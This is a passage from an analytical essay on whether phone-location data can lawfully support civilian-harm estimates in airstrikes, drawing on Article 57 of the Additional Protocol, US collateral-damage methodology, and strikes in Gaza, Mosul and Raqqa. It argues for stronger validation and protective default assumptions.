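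Phone data can mislead a careful officer who follows Article 57's rule on choosing targets. Suppose an army could destroy either of two similar weapons stores, in districts that each still hold 4,000 people. If the power has failed in only one district, phone data will make that district look emptier, and the officer will strike there.

The Protocol does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive. But according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (2020), the ban on excessive harm is absolute and does not depend on what is feasible. An attacker must not attack if the expected harm is excessive, even if no smaller weapon or better moment is available.

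### States outside the Protocol

Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Protocol, but customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, applies to them too. Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of that law contains the duties of constant care and feasible precautions. According to *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), state practice makes the rule customary. The ICRC also says that the rules on proportionality and precautions bind every party to a conflict, including armed groups such as Hamas, whether or not the conflict is between states.

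Israel has told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that it is "fully committed to the customary rules" reflected in parts of the Protocol. It listed provisions that it does not consider customary, including those on environmental damage and reprisals, but Article 57 was not among them. *Considering the Principle of Precautions* (Neuman, 2021), a 2017 talk that the former head of the Israeli military's international law department gave in a personal capacity, uses the Protocol's wording as the reference point for the customary duties. The disagreement over the evacuation map is therefore mostly about how to apply rules that Israel accepts.

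### Civilians who stay after a warning

Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Staying at home after an order to leave is not taking part in hostilities. The Lieber Institute's *The IDF, Hamas, and the Duty to Warn* (2023), an article from West Point's law-of-war centre, lists reasons people in Gaza might stay, including inability to move, support for Hamas and fear of it. None of these reasons affects their protection.

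The article also addresses an Amnesty International report that Israeli leaflets had threatened to treat people who stayed in the north as accomplices of a terrorist organisation. The copies the military published contained no such threat, and any such threat would break international law. The article quotes Neuman and Pnina Sharvit Baruch, who held the same post in the Israeli military, as writing that civilians who have not left "must be taken into account in the proportionality analysis".

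A warning can still make more attacks lawful, because the proportionality rule is less likely to forbid striking a target when fewer civilians are near it. But this holds only to the extent that civilians have left.

According to the Lieber Institute article, an effective warning must reach the people at risk and leave them time to act. It does not have to persuade everyone, and the attacker does not have to repeat it. A text message sent during a blackout reaches few of the people it is meant for, but leaflets or broadcasts may still reach them.

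### Doubt about whether anyone is home

The Protocol contains two presumptions in favour of civilians. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether fighters are using a house, school or place of worship must presume that they are not. There is more dispute over whether these presumptions bind states outside the Protocol than over whether the duty to take precautions does.

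Neither presumption covers whether a building is occupied. An officer may know that a building is a family home and that the family are civilians, and still not know whether they are inside. Nothing in Articles 50 to 52 or 57 requires the officer to assume that they are. The nearest thing to such a rule is advice from Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, which the Lieber Institute article endorses, that an attacker in reasonable doubt about whether a warning is required should give one.

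Even without a legal presumption that a house is occupied, an officer is not entitled to treat it as empty when that is uncertain. The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, and if there is a one in five chance that ten people are inside, the expected number is two.

Even that figure can be wrong in law, because the officer usually knows more than the neighbourhood's average. In the earlier example of 100 houses, one in five was full, but the houses where tracking had placed a suspect held 6.9 people on average. An officer who writes down two after receiving a tracking alert has left out the most important fact available, so although the arithmetic may be correct, two is not the harm that someone with that information should expect.

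### How American analysts estimate occupancy

American procedure comes closer to presuming that people are present. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At the first four, analysts mainly ask whether any civilian building or other protected object lies within the weapon's danger area. If none does, they usually need not estimate how many people are nearby. If they cannot remove every such object from the danger area by changing the weapon or its fuse, they go on to the fifth level and estimate casualties:

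casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical figures by building type for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mostly on the weapon and the distance. Suppose the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet for a family home at night. A two-storey house next to the target measures 30 by 40 feet, so it has 2,400 square feet of floor space, and half of that, 1,200 square feet, is in the danger area. With a casualty factor of 1, the estimate is 1.2 × 4 × 1 = 4.8, which the analyst rounds up to five.

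Analysts must include every building unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof. If they cannot observe the daily life around a tent, they treat it as a poor rural family's home. Even for a cemetery, an analyst who estimates zero casualties should record the observations that support that estimate.

Commanders can replace the table's figure with an estimate based on better intelligence about a specific building, but the new estimate is valid only while the information about the building's daily life stays current. A percentage for the whole neighbourhood does not qualify. Without intelligence about the building itself, the estimate for a house in an evacuated district stays at its normal number of residents, whereas the method reported in Gaza would lower an estimate of ten residents to two.

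The American method overestimates the number of civilians in districts that people have left, and it can badly underestimate the number in a school where displaced families are sleeping if the analyst uses the normal night-time figure for schools. It leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, and analysts do not have to use it for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that casualty estimation is not an exact science and that nobody should present an estimate as a precise count.

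The estimate also determines who may approve a strike. If the estimate for every possible time of attack exceeds the limit in the operation's rules, the secretary of defense or the president decides, unless they have delegated the decision. An estimate that is too low would leave the decision with a more junior officer.

The method is not law. The instruction states that nobody should read it as American practice on customary law, so Israel has no duty to copy it. The United States has since revised it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) refers to a July 2024 version, though students still spend three hours on casualty analysis. The method does show that an army can start from a normal number of residents for each building and lower that number only when it has evidence about that building.

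### The reasonable commander

The Protocol requires "feasible" precautions, and some states explained how they understood the word when they joined. In the declarations collected by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, one state reads it as measures feasible given "the information and means available at the time". Israeli lawyers take a similar view in the legal journal JUSTICE, where an account of Israel's operation against Iran describes the military as taking all feasible precautions in light of the circumstances at the time.

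This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In an example from the Lieber Institute article, an attacker reasonably believes that a building is empty and gives no warning. The attacker has not breached the duty to warn, even though civilians turn out to have been inside.

The example depends on the word "reasonably". An International Law Association study group, which the article quotes on warnings, asked what "an objective, reasonable commander" would have decided. Good faith is therefore not enough, because an officer can sincerely believe a figure that no careful officer would have relied on.

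Relying on an estimate is harder to defend when the officer knows its flaws. An officer told that an area is 20% full, with no reason to doubt it, may reasonably rely on the figure when time is short. The law does not require certainty, but an officer who knows that the method misses people with dead phones must take that into account, for instance by treating the figure as a minimum or looking for other evidence. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm will probably be excessive.

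The two intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine said the military had this kind of knowledge. If they are right, the estimates were not honest mistakes made under uncertainty. But they spoke anonymously, and the published reports do not show what the officer who approved any particular strike knew.

Personal criminal guilt is harder to establish than a breach of these rules. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive harm. An officer who believed an estimate of two might escape conviction even if the army had failed to take feasible precautions.

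### The disagreement

In +972 Magazine's investigation, Marta Bo, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, said that using imprecise statistical data to estimate civilian harm could be considered a violation of the principle of precaution. Human Rights Watch similarly considers phone locations too inaccurate on their own for decisions about specific strikes. Neither says that every imprecise estimate is unlawful.

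Military lawyers emphasise what an army can realistically do during a war. The Lieber Institute article, written in the war's third week, mentions the phone data as one way the Israeli military checked whether people had heeded its warnings, and judges that this military almost certainly uses a wider range of warnings than any other. On this view, relying on an imperfect estimate is lawful if a reasonable commander would have done so and nothing better was feasible.

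The two sides therefore differ mainly over what was feasible. The ICRC acknowledges that feasibility is often controversial, because it can depend on how important and urgent the target is. The Lieber Institute article itself describes a source of better information. In earlier operations, Israeli staff phoned people in a building partly to find out how many were there. When the target is a person, a call might warn them, so calling is not always an option, but watching the house would not have that drawback.

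*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an academic article on targeting software, argues that an attacker must exhaust the duties of care and precaution before and during the weighing of proportionality. An officer who starts with an estimate of two civilians and asks only whether harming two would be excessive has skipped the step of checking the estimate.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2025, covers computer systems that help commanders make decisions, and names mobile phone signals among their data sources. Its recommendations are preliminary and not binding, but they apply closely to the evacuation map. It says users should never rely on a system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and should check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. Developers and users should validate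 the data, including data on where civilians are. The ICRC also recommends deliberately slowing some decisions down.

The ICRC does not object to the tools as such and suggests designing some to track civilians and alert forces to their presence. Phone data suit that purpose well.

Geairon (2026), an individual contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog, writes that such systems shape what decision-makers can "foresee, compare and justify". The proportionality rule depends on what a commander can foresee, so a screen showing two people affects the legal judgement before the commander begins to make it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will erode if states let "probabilistic outputs" replace legal assessment. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) reports a joint statement from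 June that goes further, opposing any use of artificial intelligence to support the targeting of people. That position might not cover a calculation as simple as the one reported for houses.

The ICRC's most demanding recommendation is that armies review, after a strike, how reliable a system was and how its use affected civilians. If they find a problem, they should suspend the system until they have fixed and retested it. Article 57 does not expressly require an army to count the dead. But an army that never compares its estimates with the results cannot easily argue that it could not have known they were wrong.

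## What would show that an area is empty

An army that followed the ICRC's advice to test its population estimates would have to decide what to test them against. The researchers and aid agencies in the earlier cases compared some of their results with outside evidence, but they seldom checked the number of people in a small area at a given hour, which is what matters before an attack.

### What the cases tested

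| Case | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 2010 | Departments where people who left the capital and came back had stayed | Similar shares |
| Nepal, 2015 | Population before the earthquake | Close match, but the scaling factors came from the census |
| Papua New Guinea, 2018 | Ranking of local areas by density before the earthquake | Strong agreement (tau of 0.72) |
| Papua New Guinea, 2018 | Displaced people at 38 sites | No consistent relationship |
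| Italy, 2016–17 | Change in each municipality's population | Almost no relationship |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Displaced people in the whole country | Similar totals that counted different people |
| Gaza, 2023–24 | Displaced people in the whole Strip | Matched one UN series, then another |
| Philippines, 2025 | Displaced people from one municipality | 6.5% against an official 15.5% |

Only the comparisons in Papua New Guinea, Italy and the Philippines covered small places after a disaster, and in all of them the phone figures disagreed with the other source. The other source may have been wrong, as it probably was in Italy, so these results don't prove the phone estimates wrong. But nobody has shown that such an estimate is right for a place the size of a village. Even Aparri, the Philippine municipality, has more than 20 times as many people as an average block on the Israeli map.

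The comparisons that went well don't show that regional estimates are accurate. A national total can be right even when every regional figure is wrong, because people missing from one region's figure can be counted in another's. Leasure and colleagues say a central challenge of crisis work is that aid agencies need regional estimates but no representative data exist to check them.

### The two costs

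How good an estimate has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that people remain in a place. Treating the place as empty when people are there has a cost, H. Treating it as occupied when it is empty has another cost, D. Treating it as empty has the lower expected cost only if

p × H < (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p < D ÷ (D + H)

For an aid agency, D is a wasted lorry journey and H is what people suffer without food until the agency learns that they are there. If the agency judges H to be nine times as bad as D, it should skip a village only when the chance that anyone is there is below 10%. For an army, D is what it loses by waiting, or by using a smaller weapon, when the building turns out to be empty, and H is the deaths of the people inside. If H is 99 times as bad as D, the threshold is 1%, and if H is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

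These ratios are only illustrations, and D is not always small. When snipers are firing from a building, holding back can get soldiers killed, which raises the threshold. An aid agency can send the lorry next week, which limits H, but nobody can reverse a strike. The formula also covers only the choice between treating a place as empty and treating it as occupied. An army that treats a house as occupied may still attack it if the proportionality rule allows, but it has to take the people inside into account.

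None of the reported meanings of green on the Israeli map comes near these thresholds. An average block with 20% of its residents remaining has about 650 people in it, so someone is almost certainly there. If families left or stayed together, the probability that someone is in a given house in that block is 20%.

### What silence can rule out

Suppose instead that the map shows no phones in an area, and that each household still there has a 30% chance of showing a live phone, after allowing for flat batteries and families who never had a phone. The chance that eight households all go unseen is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. An analyst who wants to be 95% confident therefore cannot rule out eight households, or about 40 people if each has five members. The chance that nine all go unseen is only 4%, so the analyst can rule out nine or more.

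The result depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance of detecting each household. If that chance is 60%, silence cannot rule out as many as three households, and if it is 10%, as many as 28. Nobody has measured this chance in an evacuated area.

The 6% is the chance of silence if eight households are there. The chance that they are there, given silence, also depends on what the analyst had reason to believe beforehand. If it was equally likely that eight households had stayed or that nobody had, silence lowers the probability that they stayed from 50% to about 5%. If the analyst was 90% sure that they had stayed, perhaps because few families could afford the journey, silence lowers that probability only to 34%. For the single house with a 20% chance of being occupied, silence lowers the chance to 15%, which is still far above 1%.

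All of this assumes that households go silent independently, but a tower failure silences them all at once. If there is a one in five chance that the tower is down, the chance of silence with eight households present rises from 6% to about 25%. With 800 households present it is still 20%, so silence can't rule out any number of households with 95% confidence. If the tower is certainly down, a full area and an empty one look the same.

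Waiting may not help either, because a family with no phone on Monday will probably have none on Sunday. If the 30% reflects which families have a working phone, the chance of missing all eight households is still 6% after a week. It would fall to about two in a billion if each household had a new 30% chance of being seen every day.

Landmine clearance teams face the same problem when a search finds nothing. *Land Release* (2009), the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) standard for declaring land safe, allows them to release the land only if their search could reasonably have been expected to find any mines that were there. Applied to phones, the rule would require an analyst to show that the count would have detected people if they had stayed.

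### Would the count have found them?

The most basic evidence is an hourly log, for every block, of which towers were working and where people could charge a phone. It would show dead or overloaded towers and calls rerouted to a neighbouring block, all of which can make it look as if people have fled. Partial precedents exist in Haiti, where Digicel's engineers reported the share of working cells by department after Hurricane Matthew and CrisisReady listed the worst outages by day in 2021. Neither covered blocks or hours, or recorded who had electricity. Without such a log, Flowminder could only warn in 2021 that values above 80% might come from network problems. None of the published accounts of the Israeli map mentions a log like this. Even a complete log would not show whether a company had withdrawn its own figures, as Meta may have done for Luhansk and Donetsk.

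Even if every phone works, the count can be low if the people who stayed own fewer phones. Correcting for this requires a survey that asks people who stayed in an evacuated area how many working phones their household has. Flowminder's 2023 survey in Haiti asked about phone habits in ordinary life, and the separate rates that Leasure and colleagues used for each age group and sex came from the day after the invasion. No one seems to have measured a correction among the people who stayed.

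Soldiers and aid workers enter many of these places within days or weeks. If they recorded how many people they found in areas that the map showed as empty, analysts could calculate how often the map was wrong and replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure. No army or aid agency appears to have published such counts. The nearest precedent is again in mine clearance, where UNMAS recommends monitoring land after its release. If someone finds a mine there, the authorities should mark the land as hazardous again and investigate why they released it.

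These visits have to cover a random selection of the areas judged empty, because teams that choose where to go may avoid places where they expect trouble. If teams find nobody in 59 randomly chosen areas, the army can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the areas it judged empty have people in them. A 1% threshold takes 299 visits without finding anyone, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Gaza has 620 blocks, so an army would have to visit each of them about five times to reach 0.1%. A phone map could pass the test for sending lorries after a few weeks of checks, but it could almost never pass the strictest test for a strike without a second source.

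A range for the share of phones still in an area would show an officer the uncertainty that a map colour hides. Suppose two blocks each had 1,000 phones before the war, and 200 phones still connect from each of them. In one block, 780 of the other phones have reappeared elsewhere and 20 no longer connect anywhere, so between 20% and 22% of the phones are still there. In the other, 300 have reappeared elsewhere and 500 no longer connect anywhere, so the range is 20% to 70%. A map coloured by the number of phones that connect would show both blocks in the same shade. Idzalika and colleagues set the precedent for such ranges in the Philippines. An army would have to widen the ranges to allow for people without phones. No published military method uses such ranges.

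### How old the figure may be

An estimate can be out of date within a week. Just Security describes a Dutch air strike that killed everyone in a building in Mosul, Iraq, seven weeks after the American military had estimated the risk to civilians. The strike was based on intelligence that members of the Islamic State group (ISIS) and their families were using the building as temporary housing. According to the Dutch defence ministry, the ISIS members seemed to have left by the time of the strike, and two families were moving out to escape bombing nearby.

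The ministry's *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026) recommends that planners weigh the time between the last intelligence update and the use of a weapon. Under a stricter American rule, an estimate based on intelligence about a building lapses when that intelligence goes out of date. Neither sets a limit in hours. A sensible limit would depend on how quickly people can return. A figure from last month may be good enough for planning food deliveries, but a figure used for a strike should be no more than an hour old, because a family can walk back into a house in that time.

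Even a limit of minutes would leave some risk. The American-led coalition reported that a civilian died near Mosul in May 2017 after entering the target area when the weapon was already on its way. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, reproduces the coalition's statement in its archive.

### Watching from above

Imagery, contacts on the ground and calls to residents can each find people whom phone data miss, unless they miss those people for the same reasons. Suppose that phone data miss a household 70% of the time and a drone misses it 50% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, both miss it 35% of the time, and both miss all of eight such households only about once in 4,000 times. But both are likely to miss a family sheltering in a cellar without electricity.

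Leasure and colleagues point out that satellite images can show how many buildings an area has, but researchers also need field data on how many people live in each, and these data quickly go out of date. Random telephone surveys usually reach too few people to estimate an area's population. Calling a particular house is more useful, and Israeli staff did this in earlier operations.

Aerial video is good evidence that an area is occupied when it shows someone there. The Los Angeles Times (2017) describes coalition footage from west Mosul of an ISIS fighter holding a child in front of him. Coalition and Iraqi forces had considered a strike but decided against it because of the child.

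Observation is weaker evidence when it shows nobody. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation CJTF 1521* (2022), a declassified American review of a strike in Mosul on 25 May 2017, noted that the record of the observation mentioned no activity that would indicate civilians were present. Censors blacked out how long the observation lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether it was long enough to notice a family that stayed indoors.

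Almost ten weeks earlier, an American strike in the same city had killed more than 100 people whom nobody had seen. On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi special forces attacking in the al-Jadida district came under fire from two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a house. A coalition aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb. Isler (2017), the American general who led the inquiry, found in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the bomb had set off explosives ISIS had placed in the house. The house collapsed, killing 101 civilians on the lower floors, and the blast killed four more next door. Witnesses thought another 36 people might have been inside.

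The Iraqi forces had held the same line for three days, watching the area continuously with a direct view of the house. Neither they nor the coalition's surveillance saw the families, more than 100 people, go in. Welna, a correspondent for the American broadcaster NPR, reported Isler's explanation that bad weather had prevented the usual drone video for two days before the strike and on the morning itself, and that the Iraqi soldiers could see the back of the house but not all of the front.

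According to Isler, coalition surveillance had seen ISIS fighters forcing families out of their homes in the district. The families had to go somewhere, so this should have made the watchers suspect that a house nearby might be filling up. A well-known neighbour had invited them into his. Crowded houses were common in the city. Human Rights Watch (2017) found that residents and displaced people in west Mosul had sheltered in them for months. A calculation that spreads the remaining people evenly over the houses, like the one that intelligence sources described in Gaza, would have put only a few in each.

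Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there. That is probably fair, since the officer had to decide while the snipers were firing and the staff had checked what Isler calls "historical civilian population reporting". The officer also expected the damage to stay on the second floor, and later analysis suggested that the bomb alone would have damaged no more than a fifth of the building. A correct count of civilians might therefore not have changed the damage forecast, but an officer who knew that more than 100 people were downstairs would probably have looked for another way to deal with the snipers. *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017), a report by the civilian-protection organisations CIVIC and InterAction, cites the strike as a case where more could have been done to reduce the risk.

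Other sources might have found the families. At five people to a household, at least 20 households were in the house. If each had had a 30% chance of showing a live phone, the chance of detecting none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Isler's summary does not mention phones, and they would have helped only if the network worked and the families still had them. The neighbours were another possible source, since the owner had invited the displaced families and the man next door had talked to the fighters. Asking them could have been dangerous for whoever answered, but they might have known about people whom a camera on the wrong side of the house could not see.

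### Counting after a strike

A count of the dead can test an army's estimates only if it uses a different source, because the same source would repeat the same mistake. *Civilian Casualties*, an essay from the American research institute RAND, describes a night strike on a former school before the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. When reports of civilian deaths emerged, officials looked at surveillance images, saw no clear sign of civilians in the rubble, and dismissed the reports. Human Rights Watch staff then went to the site, learned that families had been sheltering in the school, and listed 40 of the dead by name. RAND's researchers saw the same pattern dozens of times.

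RAND's most likely figure for civilians killed by the coalition in Raqqa was 774, while the coalition's own figure was 178, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). If the coalition had used its own figure to check its estimates from before the strikes, they would have seemed much more accurate than they were. The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reports monitoring groups' complaint that American personnel very rarely interviewed witnesses and tended to accept only deaths visible in their own feeds.

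The Dutch report on Mosul suggests that the military consider monitoring outside sources, such as local news, soon after a strike. That would be an improvement, but there is no published precedent for going further and using counts from those sources to correct a population model, for instance by raising the estimates for the next houses when earlier ones prove too low.

### Letting outsiders check

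Outside auditors can catch errors that an army does not want to look for. In 2015 a Dutch strike in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. *Netherlands Admits Killing Up to 70 Civilians in 2015 Iraq Airstrike* reports that the defence ministry later said the available intelligence had shown no civilians living in the area. The Dutch could not verify that intelligence, which came from the Americans. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that the morning after the strike, a Dutch commander ticked "no" on a form asking about suspected civilian harm, because he had not seen "hard evidence".

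The Dutch parliament asked for an independent inquiry, which began in 2020 and delivered its report in January 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The minister accepted all of its recommendations. Two months after the report, the military found a video at one of its bases that it had previously said had been overwritten the day after the strike. The video showed that the bombing had wiped out the industrial area and badly damaged the homes around it. The inquiry's members said they would change their conclusions and called for hearings under oath.

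Hawija is a precedent for an outside audit of a single strike, but that audit took almost ten years. A population map would be simpler to audit in one respect, because auditors could test it while it is in use by comparing its figures for randomly chosen blocks with what soldiers or aid workers found there. They would need the original records, and the Dutch video shows why an army's summary is not enough. No outside body appears to have done this for any of the phone-based estimates used in Haiti, Ukraine or Gaza.

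### When there is no data

Every system needs a rule for blocks without data, and the safest is to assume that the people who lived there still do. After al-Jadida, Welna reported, coalition commanders assumed that every house in the tenth of Mosul still under ISIS control held civilians. The American casualty method likewise starts from a building's normal number of occupants. When the Facebook figures for Luhansk and Donetsk fell to zero, Leasure and colleagues kept using the last counts from before the drop. The data also contained sporadic zeros elsewhere, so treating every zero as a true count would have shown regions as empty more than once.

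UNMAS advises against recording land as suspected of holding mines merely because it is inaccessible or little is known about it, since a suspicion needs some evidence. Once there is good reason to suspect a piece of land, UNMAS wants nobody to release it without a credible and well-documented process. In a neighbourhood where people lived last month, there is already evidence of civilians. On the same principle, it should stay on the list of inhabited places until someone has good evidence that its people have left.

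### Objections

Much of this work can be done even in war, because it happens before any particular decision. Operators' systems can log tower failures automatically, and teams can survey people or check areas between battles. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03*, a guide to the mine action standards, calls for national authorities to define in advance how much effort gives the confidence they want, and an army could do the same. Assuming that residents are present takes no time, and the coalition adopted that rule in the middle of a battle.

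The objection is stronger when troops are under fire. The bomb at al-Jadida was the sixth of 81 weapons that coalition forces used that day in support of one Iraqi operation, and nobody could have watched each target for hours. Then D is large, and a commander may have to accept a higher risk. But a suspect asleep at home will usually still be there an hour later, so delay matters much less. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND's study of Raqqa named a lack of good intelligence as a major cause of civilian casualties, even though the study found that the Pentagon had followed its own procedures. That is a reason to collect the information before the fighting starts.

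Rough data are often better than none for aid, and a high phone count is a good reason not to bomb a block. But a low phone count can be worse than none, because an army that discards it still has the number of people who lived there before the war. In the earlier example of a district with 10,000 residents, 4,000 had stayed and the phone-based estimate was about 1,050. The pre-war figure is two and a half times too high, and the phone figure is nearly four times too low. The pre-war figure is proportionally closer, and it protects people because it overestimates how many are still there.

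The hardest objection to strict tests is that they would make every area count as occupied, so an army could never act on an evacuation. Mine clearance has had a similar problem, with teams spending most of their effort on safe ground. A 2004 study of 15 programmes found mines or other explosive remnants in only 2% of the 292 square kilometres that teams had physically cleared, according to the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2011). GICHD's answer was to use cheaper, faster surveys to release land where full clearance was unnecessary. The UNMAS standard still requires the same confidence in land released after a survey as in cleared land.

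An army could work through an evacuated district in the same way. Staff would use the phone map to find blocks that seem to be emptying, and the tower log to exclude those where a lack of phone signals is not evidence that people have left. They would then call residents and send drones to the remaining blocks, and soldiers would search the few buildings where it still mattered whether civilians were inside. UNMAS also accepts that some risk remains, and ends its searches when more effort would be unreasonable for the result expected.

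Some empty buildings would still count as occupied, and an army would sometimes hold back or choose a smaller bomb for no benefit. Fighters would survive in some of those buildings, and some of them would later kill soldiers. That harm should be counted in D. But counting a house as occupied does not rule out attacking it. Coalition aircraft were still bombing targets in Mosul in the month when commanders assumed that every house under ISIS control had civilians in it.
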